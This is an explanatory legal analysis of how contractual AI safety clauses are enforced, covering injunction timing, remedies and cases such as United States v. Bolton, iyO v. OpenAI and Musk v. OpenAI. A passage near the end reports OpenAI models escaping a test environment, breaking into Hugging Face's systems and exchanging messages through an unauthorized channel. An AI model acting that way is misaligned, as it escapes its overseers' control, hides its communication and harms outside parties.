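# Legal Remedies for Breach of Contractual AI Safety Obligations

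## What AI safety contracts promise and what the law offers when they are broken

Companies that build advanced AI models promise to test a model before release, to let outsiders examine it, or to hold it back if it proves dangerous. Most of these promises appear in policies on the companies' websites, but some are in contracts with customers, investors, governments or affiliated charities. A safety clause is a contract term that requires a developer to take, or refrain from, a step in order to reduce risk from a model. If the developer (the promisor) breaks a safety clause, the party it made the promise to (the promisee) can ask a court or an arbitrator for a remedy, usually an order or a sum of money.

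Most safety clauses concern release, when a developer makes a model available outside the company. The developer can offer the model through a hosted service, which it can later switch off, or publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone copy and run it. A remedy after release may come too late, because others may already have copied the weights. No court appears to have ruled on a safety clause yet, so lawyers have to reason from disputes over other kinds of promises and from the few public AI agreements.

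### Policies, statutes and contracts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also provided for their own revision. Unlike a party to a contract, a developer can rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent. Common-law courts generally enforce promises that form part of an exchange. No one has given the developer anything in return for its policy, and a promise published to the whole world rarely qualifies, though a person who reasonably relied on it may sometimes have a claim.

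Promises to a government can be just as weak. Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, with no penalty for ignoring them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the companies' conduct an average score of 53%, and 17% on the commitment to secure model weights. They counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, and the White House had set up no way to tell which.

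A stated mission is an even weaker basis for a contract claim. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued the company, alleging that it took his money and then abandoned its nonprofit purpose. At trial he acknowledged that no contract governed the donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026); he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the corporate charter. ArcaMax reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide what legal weight that understanding carried.

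The legislature imposes statutory duties, and a developer cannot remove them by contract. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one of an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating the statute. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the safeguards for a coding model. The second, in September, concerned risk assessments that OpenAI had committed to publish, as reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

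Under SB 53, though, the developer writes the framework that it must obey. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework for SB 53 and its European counterpart, narrower than the safety policy it already had. OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations under the older policy, but "may solicit and obtain input" under the new framework. The new framework also largely leaves out models in internal use, which the older policy covers.

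By contrast, the promisee in a contract has a say in the wording, and the developer cannot change it alone. The promisee can also sue without waiting for a regulator to act. But because the duty belongs to the two parties, they can agree to weaken or waive it, and a promisee that cares more about early access to a model than about its safety may do so. A contract can also incorporate a policy, if the developer promises a customer to follow its published framework. The parties then have to specify whether that means the framework as it stood at signing or whatever version the developer has published since.

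### Five kinds of safety clause

Safety clauses differ in what they require, and so in the moment at which a promisee can first point to a breach.

| Clause | What the developer promises | When a breach occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | To complete specified evaluations before release | At release, if the tests are missing or incomplete |
| Notice | To tell the promisee a set number of days before release | On the day the notice falls due |
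| Access | To let evaluators examine the model at an agreed stage | When the developer refuses access or delays it |
| Approval | Not to release until a named body consents | At release without consent |
| Halt | To stop release or development once the model crosses a risk threshold | When the developer carries on past the threshold |

Halt clauses look the most powerful, but their breach may be the hardest to prove. Someone has to show that the model crossed the threshold, and the developer normally runs the measurements and holds the results. Much of the language in published policies would make proof even harder if copied into a contract. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, commits the development team to "apply appropriate safeguards" above certain thresholds, and honest experts could disagree about what is appropriate. Under an approval clause, a court would only have to decide whether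 the body consented and when.

Notice clauses do little by themselves to make a model safer. They are valuable because they help the promisee enforce the other four kinds of clause, since a promisee that first learns of a release from the news is too late to prevent it.

The best-known access arrangements are between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the center evaluate models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated arrangements dating from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments. But Tom's Hardware calls the evaluations voluntary, which suggests that a developer could withdraw without breaching anything, and that access depends more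 on goodwill, or on fear of what the government might do next, than on contract law.

### The OpenAI–California memorandum

OpenAI's restructuring produced a fuller example. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have opposed the change. He agreed not to, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, obtained parallel commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

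The memorandum has the ordinary marks of an enforceable contract, though no court has had to decide the point. OpenAI's undertakings follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and the signatories confirm their authority to bind each side. Each side also gives something up, since OpenAI accepts the conditions and the Attorney General promises in paragraph 22 not to object. On the other hand, the memorandum's title sounds informal, and OpenAI's undertakings appear under the heading "Representations", a word that lawyers use for statements of fact.

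The main safety promise, in paragraph 9, depends on a second contract. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit and the company undertake to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to the Attorney General but need not publish it, and Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the terms by September 2026. The memorandum ties the right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring. That does not help outsiders much, because the committee's earlier powers apparently rest on a board document of September 2024 that is also private, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) noted.

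This two-step structure matters for enforcement because only the Attorney General and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. The company that trains and releases the models has a duty to seek approval, but it owes that duty to the nonprofit under the unpublished contract. If the company released a model over the committee's objection, the obvious claimant would be the nonprofit, but nearly all the directors who would decide whether to sue also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the only exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, has since appointed Paul Christiano, who will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. Whether a court would directly order the company to comply with the approval right is a separate and harder question.

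Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This authority is broad, since OpenAI cannot answer the committee by showing that the model passed its tests. But OpenAI promised only that the committee would hold the power. If the committee examined a dangerous model and allowed its release, nobody would have breached paragraph 11, and the Attorney General would have to argue instead that the directors had failed in their duties to the charity. There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays on two occasions, had caused others by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge what was at stake.

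The notice provisions point elsewhere. Under paragraph 19 the nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment weakening the nonprofit's special class of shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Under paragraph 20, a notice that omits required information does not count as filed. The list of events that require notice does not include model releases, so the Attorney General has three weeks to consider a relocation of the head office but no contractual right to hear about a new model before the public does. Paragraph 11 also requires the nonprofit to warn him of material changes to the committee's authority, but does not set how many days ahead. Senior company officials must be available to meet his office quarterly,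 which is a long interval when a release may be only weeks away.

Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both sides have consented to its jurisdiction, which avoids a preliminary dispute on that point and keeps the case out of private arbitration. Under paragraph 27, the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. This prevents OpenAI from ending it alone, but on its face it also prevents the Attorney General from threatening to leave, as an ordinary customer could. He had already given up his strongest leverage by agreeing not to object to the restructuring, although paragraph 22 makes that promise conditional on his having received all the material facts.

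The memorandum does not specify any remedies. Commercial parties often fix a sum payable on breach, allow a period to put things right, or agree in advance that a breach would cause harm that money cannot repair, but the memorandum has no such terms. The omission does not make the promises unenforceable, but it means that a judge would fall back on the general law of contract, alongside whatever powers the Attorney General has under statute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in its caption.

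### Breach, remedies and the preference for money

A breach is a failure, without legal excuse, to perform a contractual duty when it is due. A promisor that makes clear beforehand that it will not perform has repudiated the contract, and the promisee can usually treat the repudiation as a breach at once. A breach is material if it is serious enough to release the other side from its remaining duties. American judges weigh, among other things, how much of the expected benefit the promisee has lost, whether money could make up for it, and how likely the promisor is to fix the failure. A developer that delivers an evaluation report two days late has probably committed a breach but not a material one, while failing to commission the evaluation at all is much more likely to be material.

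Some remedies are court orders. A temporary restraining order preserves the existing situation for a few days until a judge can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction forbids or requires conduct until the case is decided. To get either, the promisee must normally show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not adequately compensate for. Specific performance, ordered at the end of a case, requires the promisor to do what it promised. The promisee can also end the contract and stop paying after a material breach without going to court, but a court may later find that the breach was not material.

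The standard money award is expectation damages, which put the promisee where performance would have put it. Liquidated damages are a sum the parties fixed in the contract as payable on breach, and courts enforce it unless it is a penalty. Disgorgement makes the party in breach hand over its profit from the breach, but courts rarely order it for breach of contract alone.

The preference for money is partly an accident of English history. The old common-law courts could award only money for most broken promises. A separate court, Chancery, could order a person to act, on pain of imprisonment, but it did so only when the common-law remedy was inadequate. England merged the two systems in the 1870s and the US federal courts did so in 1938, but a promisee who wants specific performance must still show that damages would be inadequate. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, even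 wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. Under German and French law, by contrast, a promisee can ordinarily demand the performance itself.

Modern arguments also support the common-law order. A disappointed buyer can use the money to find another seller, and the judge does not have to supervise anyone's work. Economists add that a promisor who can cover the promisee's full loss and still come out ahead should be free to pay instead of performing, since nobody ends up worse off. This last argument holds only if the promisee bears the whole loss. That is often true of a late shipment of steel but generally not of a breached safety clause, because an accident with a powerful model would mostly hurt people who were not parties to the contract.

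### A bank, a developer and a skipped evaluation

A hypothetical case makes the remedies easier to compare. A bank pays an AI developer $200m over two years to use its models. The developer promises not to release any model above a stated capability threshold until an independent evaluator has reported on it. It also promises to give the bank 14 days' notice of any such release. The evaluation costs $5m and takes six weeks.

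The developer now has a model above the threshold and is thinking of skipping the evaluation. Skipping it would earn the developer an extra $300m in profit but add a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $100bn. The bank would bear $50m of that cost, or 0.05%, and outsiders would bear the rest.

The bank has a testing clause and a notice clause, but no right to approve the release. The evaluator must report, but even if the report were damning, the developer could release the model the next morning without breaking its promise, so long as it had given notice. The fourteen-day notice period is also much shorter than the six weeks for testing, so if notice arrives before the evaluator has started work, the bank knows at once that the developer cannot keep both its promise and its release date.

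## How much time there is to stop a release

A judge can forbid a release only before it happens. By then, the bank must have learned of the breach, gathered proof, filed papers and had a hearing. If it runs out of time, it can recover only money.

### When an order stops being useful

The time available depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. If the model is hosted, a judge who rules two weeks after its release can still order the developer to switch off all access. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 on the US government's orders, which shows that withdrawal is feasible.

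If the extra accident risk in the bank's case were spread evenly over the two years of the contract, switching off a hosted model on day 14 would avoid about 98% of it. The real share is probably lower, since attackers may try a new model hardest in its first days. Users also keep any output they already have, including working attack code, and a rival may have trained its own model on that output. After release, the judge also has a new reason to hesitate, because customers who have built products on the model will object to losing it.

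Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own download page but cannot delete the copies others made. The time to stop a release therefore ends at publication, or earlier if the developer has already sent the files to outside partners preparing for the launch.

### United States v. Bolton

The closest precedent concerns a book by John Bolton, who became US national security adviser in April 2018 and signed three confidentiality agreements. Two of them barred him from showing anyone a manuscript containing certain intelligence until the government approved it in writing, a restriction equivalent to an approval clause in an AI developer's contract.

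Bolton left office in September 2019, signed a book deal worth a reported $2m, and submitted his manuscript for review on December 30. The Justice Department's *Emergency Application for Temporary Restraining Order and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) describes what happened next. The reviewing official, Ellen Knight, went through the text with him for months, and by April 27, 2020 she thought the classified material was gone, but she did not send the written approval. A second official began another review on May 2, and on May 7 Knight told Bolton that the process was still under way. He heard nothing more for a month, and meanwhile delivered the final text to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, without telling the government.

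The government learned of the planned release of Bolton's book from press reports on June 7. Three days later, Bolton's lawyer told it that the publisher had already printed the books and shipped them to distributors. The government sued on June 16 and asked for an emergency order the next day, according to *United States v. Bolton* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2020). The official publication date was June 23.

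In *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused on June 20 to block the release of Bolton's book, because an order would no longer prevent the harm. More than 200,000 copies had gone to American booksellers and thousands more abroad, and excerpts were all over the internet. Lamberth refused even though he found that Bolton had probably published classified material in breach of his agreements. He also found that free speech law did not excuse Bolton, because courts had long upheld prepublication review.

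The government had also asked Lamberth to order Bolton to tell the publisher to retrieve and destroy the copies. Lamberth would not order a nationwide seizure of a political memoir. As a fallback, the government argued that an injunction would limit further spread, for example by delaying the audiobook. He wrote that "the damage is done" and rejected that argument too, since one person with a copy could post the contents from a coffee shop.

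The government had to act before the books left the warehouse, not just before publication day. The books had left by June 10 at the latest, and the government had learned of the plan on June 7, so it had at most three days and quite possibly none. For open weights, the equivalent deadline is when the files first leave the developer's control, regardless of the announced launch date.

The government was also better placed than most promisees would be, because it already had the manuscript and could show the judge the offending passages within days. A bank that suspects a developer of skipping an evaluation has no comparable evidence at the start.

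A promisee could argue that, unlike a secret, which loses its confidentiality once a single copy circulates, a model may become more dangerous as more people run it, so taking down the official copy could still help by making the model harder to find. That seems right for petty misuse, but it is much less convincing for the rare catastrophe that most safety clauses are meant to prevent, because one capable attacker needs only one copy.

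### How long courts take

Lamberth ruled three days after the application, which is near the fast end for a contested request, though in an extreme case a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The order normally expires after 14 days, but the judge can extend it for another 14 for good reason, or for longer if the other side agrees.

A restraining order in a trademark case against OpenAI took longer but still came quickly. On May 21, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, the hardware company of the designer Jony Ive. iyO, a startup developing an AI "audio computer" worn in the ear, thought the name was too close to its own. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), iyO sued and asked for a restraining order on June 9, and Judge Trina Thompson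 granted it on June 20. That was 11 days after filing and 30 days after the announcement. OpenAI soon removed the launch video, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI embarrassingly pulls Jony Ive video, io announcement due to trademark suit* (2025).

Eleven days is optimistic for a promisee. Under the federal trademark statute, judges presume irreparable harm once the plaintiff shows that it will probably win, and the defendant has to rebut the presumption. A promisee suing on a contract gets no such presumption and must prove irreparable harm. iyO also needed little evidence from inside OpenAI, since the video was public.

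A court usually takes weeks or months to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction. In iyO's case against OpenAI, Judge Thompson first scheduled a hearing for October 2025, but iyO did not file its motion until February 20, 2026, after an appeal. She granted it on April 23, about nine weeks later. The restraining order against OpenAI stayed in force throughout. It lasted ten months, far beyond the usual limit, and the appeal judges treated it as a preliminary injunction partly for that reason. In Musk v. OpenAI, the judge took about three months to refuse a preliminary injunction, while Anthropic obtained one against the Department of War in under three weeks in March 2026.

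If both sides need a final answer, a court can bring the trial forward. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes without a jury, is known for this. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court set a five-day trial for October, about 14 weeks after filing. Even that schedule, which is very fast for a trial, is slow compared with a model launch.

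Delay on appeal favors whichever side won the first ruling. OpenAI appealed the iyO order on June 26, 2025, and obeyed it for more than five months before losing on December 3. If the judge had refused the order, OpenAI would have been using the name for those five months while iyO appealed. A promisee who loses the first ruling can ask the appeal court for emergency relief, but if the developer is about to publish weights, the first judge's decision is likely to be the only one that matters.

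Gathering evidence also takes time. In the iyO case, the parties answered each other's first requests for documents on February 6, 2026, seven weeks after receiving them. iyO complained that the defendants had refused to produce anything in response to 92 requests. The defendants said they had answered most of those by confirming that no such documents existed. A judge can order faster disclosure, but a promisee that wants a restraining order within days must already have its own evidence when it files.

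After winning an order, a plaintiff still has to make sure the defendant complies with it. In July 2025, iyO accused the defendants of violating the order in its case. Thompson heard the complaint two months later and rejected it.

### How late outsiders learn of a possible breach

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, illustrates how soon an outsider could have gone to court. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a published policy, not a contract, but the sequence of events would have looked much the same if a customer had written the policy into its agreement with OpenAI.

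OpenAI released the model on February 5, 2026 and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. Under the framework, a High rating calls for several safeguards, including protections against a model that deceives or sabotages its own developer when staff use it internally. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers could think that High cyber capability alone required those internal protections. OpenAI said that it had meant to require them only when that capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this model had it.

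The Midas Project publicly disagreed, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported its allegation on February 10, five days after the release. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that proxy tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group's judgment supported its view, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

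The facts were hardly in dispute. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and that its monitoring of internal use would not be an adequate safeguard against the internal risks. The argument was about what the framework required. A promisee with the same words in its contract could have asked a judge to decide that question, using the system card as evidence, but not before February 5, when the card was published with the model. Because GPT-5.3-Codex was a hosted model, an order to restrict access would still have had some effect after release. If the weights had been openly released, the evidence would have arrived too late for such an order to be useful.

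Some outsiders did know more in advance, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart had early access to the model, and two private firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested near-final versions. None of them had the job of enforcing a customer's contract, and evaluators typically work under confidentiality terms. A promisee can easily address the confidentiality problem when it negotiates, by requiring the developer to let the evaluator say whether it has started work and whether it has finished.

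Even the developer sometimes does not know that it has lost control of its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and the agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May 12. The California Attorney General notes in his complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

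The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily on July 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attorney general sued nearly four months later, on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). One of the two models had not been released, so a clause that applied only at release would not have covered it.

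The incident also reopened the February dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, wrote that the models had reportedly worked alone for days and that the Midas Project's founder asked where the internal safeguards were now. Better evidence about OpenAI's models therefore emerged more than five months after the release that prompted the dispute.

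### Acting before the breach

The doctrine of anticipatory repudiation, which lets a promisee treat a repudiation as an immediate breach, goes back to the English case Hochster v. De la Tour (1853). De la Tour hired Hochster as a courier for a European tour starting on June 1, then wrote on May 11 to say he no longer wanted him. Hochster sued on May 22. De la Tour objected that nobody could break a contract before performance was due, but the court allowed the claim.

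The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, defines repudiation in section 250. A promisor repudiates if it tells the promisee that it will commit a breach serious enough to justify damages for the whole contract, or if it voluntarily does something that makes it unable, or apparently unable, to perform without such a breach. A developer that writes "we will release on the 15th without the evaluation" has clearly repudiated, assuming the evaluation matters enough to the contract. It can still retract the statement until the promisee relies on it or treats it as final.

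Most developers would write something vaguer, such as an announcement of a release date that leaves too little time for the evaluation. The developer could still keep its promise by moving the date, so a judge might well decide that it has not yet repudiated the contract.

Under Section 251, a promisee with reasonable grounds to expect a serious breach can demand adequate assurance of performance, and can treat a failure to provide it within a reasonable time as a repudiation. In the bank's case, a signed contract with the evaluator and a written promise to hold the release until the report arrives would be adequate, but a statement that the developer takes safety seriously would not.

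The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, has a similar rule in section 2-609. The demand must be in writing, and a reasonable time to respond cannot exceed 30 days. Access to a hosted model looks more like a service than a sale of goods, so the bank would probably have to rely on the general law, and states differ on whether that law includes the right. New York's highest court extended the right in 1998 to complex long-term commercial contracts between companies. English law has no general equivalent, so an English promisee must show an actual repudiation or include a right to assurance in the contract.

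Repudiation lets the promisee claim damages and stop performing, but halting a release requires an injunction against a threatened breach. In federal court, the dispute must also be ripe, meaning that it cannot depend on events that may never happen. OpenAI and its co-defendants argued that iyO's trademark claim was not ripe because they had no product on sale and did not plan to sell one for at least a year. The Ninth Circuit held in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025) that the infringement was "sufficiently imminent" because the defendants had a working prototype, planned to release a competing product in 2026 and meant to market it under the disputed name.

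The decision is not binding precedent, and the judges also thought the launch video might itself have been an infringement. Still, a finished model two weeks from its release date is much closer to the market than a prototype a year from release. Claims under testing and notice clauses should therefore pass the ripeness test easily once the developer has set a date. Ripeness is harder to show for a halt clause, because nobody knows whether the model will cross the threshold until someone measures it.

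A developer may also respond to a lawsuit by postponing the release and asking the judge to drop the matter. OpenAI tried something similar in February 2026, when it said it had decided not to use the "io" name. Judge Thompson granted the injunction anyway, because the defendants had not made it "absolutely clear" that they would not go back to the name. If a developer says only that the release is on hold, the promisee could make the same argument.

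### The bank's timetable

The table applies these durations to the bank. It assumes that the bank needs two days to confirm with the evaluator that the work has not started, gives the developer two days to answer a demand for assurance, and files the next day. The last two rows use the three days from the Bolton case and the 11 days from the iyO case.

| Step | With 14 days' notice | With no notice |
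|---|---|---|
| Bank learns of the release | 14 days before release | Release day |
| Evaluator confirms that it has not started | 12 days before | 2 days after |
| Deadline for the developer's assurance | 10 days before | No demand needed |
| Bank files and asks for a restraining order | 9 days before | 3 days after |
| Ruling at the Bolton pace | 6 days before | 6 days after |
| Ruling at the iyO pace | 2 days after | 14 days after |

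Without advance notice of the release, both rulings come too late to stop the release of open weights. If the model is hosted, the bank can still ask the judge to suspend access, but by then the public will have used the model for one or two weeks.

With notice, the outcome depends on how quickly the judge rules. At the slower pace, the ruling comes two days after release, even though the bank acted promptly. The bank could save two days by filing without waiting for an answer to its demand, but the ruling would still come on release day, and the developer could complain that it had no chance to respond. Asking the judge to rule before a stated date, as the government did in Bolton, would probably help more. If the contract requires arbitration, the bank may be able to request an emergency arbitrator, which some arbitration bodies appoint within a day or two.

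A longer notice period would be safer. OpenAI's memorandum with California sets a 21-day period for certain corporate changes. With that much notice, the same steps would lead to a ruling five days before release, even at the iyO pace.

All this assumes that the developer gives notice. A developer that means to skip the evaluation knows that notice will invite a lawsuit, so it has a reason to skip the notice too. Skipping the notice is a second breach and very easy to prove, but proof after release does not bring back published weights. Notice is more useful against a developer that sincerely believes it has complied. OpenAI published its reading of the framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and a company that open about its position might well have told a customer two weeks earlier if a contract had required it.

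Even a restraining order would leave the bank short of time. Suppose the judge grants it six days before the planned release and the developer hires the evaluator that same day. The report would be ready 36 days after the planned release date, but the order, even with a 14-day extension, would expire 22 days after that date. Unless the developer agreed to wait, the bank would need a preliminary injunction within four weeks of the order to cover the remaining two weeks.

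## Temporary court orders against a release

To stop the release, the bank would ask first for a temporary restraining order and then for a preliminary injunction. Federal judges apply much the same test to both. The Supreme Court set out the current test in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a case about naval exercises off southern California. Environmental groups argued that the Navy's sonar was injuring whales and that it had not prepared the full environmental study required by federal law. The lower courts restricted the sonar, partly because they saw a possibility of irreparable harm.

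The Supreme Court threw out the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. It held that to get a temporary order, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably, not just possibly, suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had been required to do the study. It reasoned that even if the whales would suffer, the country's need for sailors who could find enemy submarines mattered more.

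A skipped AI evaluation is much like the missing study. In both cases, the plaintiff objects that someone went ahead without finding out how dangerous the activity is, and without that information the plaintiff cannot say how much harm to expect.

### Applying the test to the bank

A clearly worded clause helps most with the first requirement, likely success. The bank must show that it will probably prove a valid contract, its own compliance and a threatened breach. For a testing clause, a letter from the evaluator confirming that it has not started work would be nearly enough. Proof is harder to get for a halt clause. Ambiguity also helps the developer. A judge who thought both readings of OpenAI's framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were reasonable could hardly find that the promisee would probably win.

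Irreparable harm is harder to show. The harm must be to the plaintiff, so the bank cannot rely on the damage an accident would do to everyone else. Its own $50m share of the loss is financial, so a later award could in principle replace it. The bank could answer that a developer facing $100bn in claims would be bankrupt, and courts treat damages as inadequate when the defendant is unlikely to be able to pay them. But since *Winter* the harm must be likely, and the skipped evaluation adds only a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident.

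The bank would do better to argue that the harm is the release of an untested model, which is almost certain to happen and, with open weights, impossible to undo. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, made a similar argument in Sierra Club v. Marsh (1989), a case about a cargo port planned for an island in Maine. He wrote that when officials approve a project without the legally required environmental study, the added risk of a bad decision is itself a harm. Judges have become warier of that argument since later Supreme Court decisions, including Winter. Breyer was also interpreting a statute rather than a contract.

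An approval clause strengthens the promisee's case. In Wisdom Import Sales v. Labatt Brewing (2003), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an injunction protecting a minority investor's right to veto certain deals. The investor had bargained for a say in the decision, and money could not make up for losing that say once the other side had gone ahead. A nonprofit whose committee has the right to approve releases could make nearly the same argument.

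The balance of hardships seems to favor the developer. Waiting for the evaluation would cost it $300m, while the bank's expected loss from an accident is only $50,000. The bank's best reply is that judges often discount hardship that a defendant has brought on itself, and the developer agreed to wait, took money for agreeing, and could have hired the evaluator six weeks earlier.

The danger to outsiders first counts when the judge considers the public interest. Their expected loss is about $100m, some 2,000 times the bank's. In response, the developer will point to the customers who want the model and perhaps, as the Navy did, to national security. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model and raised no objection, the developer would surely mention that too. A judge with only a few days and no technical background may well give the Center's lack of objection a lot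 of weight.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is the closest a court has come to applying this test to promises about how an AI company would behave. Musk, his AI company xAI, and other plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company, sharing directors with Microsoft, doing business with firms in which the defendants had a financial interest, and discouraging its investors from funding rivals. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four requests on March 4, 2025, in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

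The request about the conversion is the most relevant to safety clauses. Musk had given OpenAI more than $44m, and he argued that the money came with a binding promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. His evidence was a series of emails. In a 2017 exchange, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" No contract or gift document set out terms. The judge thought the emails suggestive, but she called Musk's chance of winning "a toss-up", which was not enough for a temporary order.

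If the promise existed, she agreed with Musk on everything else. She wrote that an injunction would serve the public interest, and that temporarily holding OpenAI to its existing structure would not be unfair if the case moved quickly. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes irreparable harm. Musk therefore lost on the one point that a signed contract would have helped him prove. This is somewhat encouraging for the bank, but the harm the judge accepted was harm to the public through the misuse of tax-deductible donations, which matters in a claim about a charitable trust. A commercial customer would still have to show harm of its own.

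The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, uses a more lenient version of the test. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements. Gonzalez Rogers cited this version but still denied Musk's request. It may not help a promisee with an ambiguous clause either.

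She refused the other requests for reasons that a promisee could easily run into:

- For the claim about investors, xAI relied on three news articles and could not produce a sworn statement from a single investor. Altman denied the allegation under oath. The judge gave the articles little weight, and she ignored most of the evidence that xAI added in its reply because it should have come with the original motion.
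- xAI said it was losing investors, but it had raised more than $11bn.
- The two people accused of linking the OpenAI and Microsoft boards had left their OpenAI positions months before the plaintiffs made that claim, so there was nothing to stop. Unlike OpenAI in the iyO case, they had stopped before the plaintiffs sued over it, which left the plaintiffs to prove that the threat was still real.
- While the judge was considering the motion, Musk offered to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4bn. She did not need to rule on the point, but she remarked that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

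A bank that has just asked for early access to a model will struggle to persuade a judge that releasing it would be disastrous.

Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial on the conversion in the fall of 2025, since the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial took place in the spring of 2026, about six months after OpenAI had completed its restructuring and too late to prevent it. Musk was asking the court to unwind the new structure and redirect $150bn to a charitable trust.

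On May 18, 2026, the jury found after two hours of deliberation that Elon Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing OpenAI (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

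Deadlines like this one are a risk mainly for claims over promises about a company's general direction, where nobody can say exactly when the breach began. A testing clause has a clear date of breach, and a plaintiff is unlikely to wait three years to sue over it. Shorter delays matter more, because a plaintiff who knows about a planned release and does nothing for several weeks will find it hard to convince a judge that the matter is urgent.

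### Clauses that declare any breach irreparable

Because irreparable harm is hard to prove, the parties to many commercial contracts agree in advance that a breach would cause it and that the injured party may seek an injunction. Courts differ in how much weight they give these clauses.

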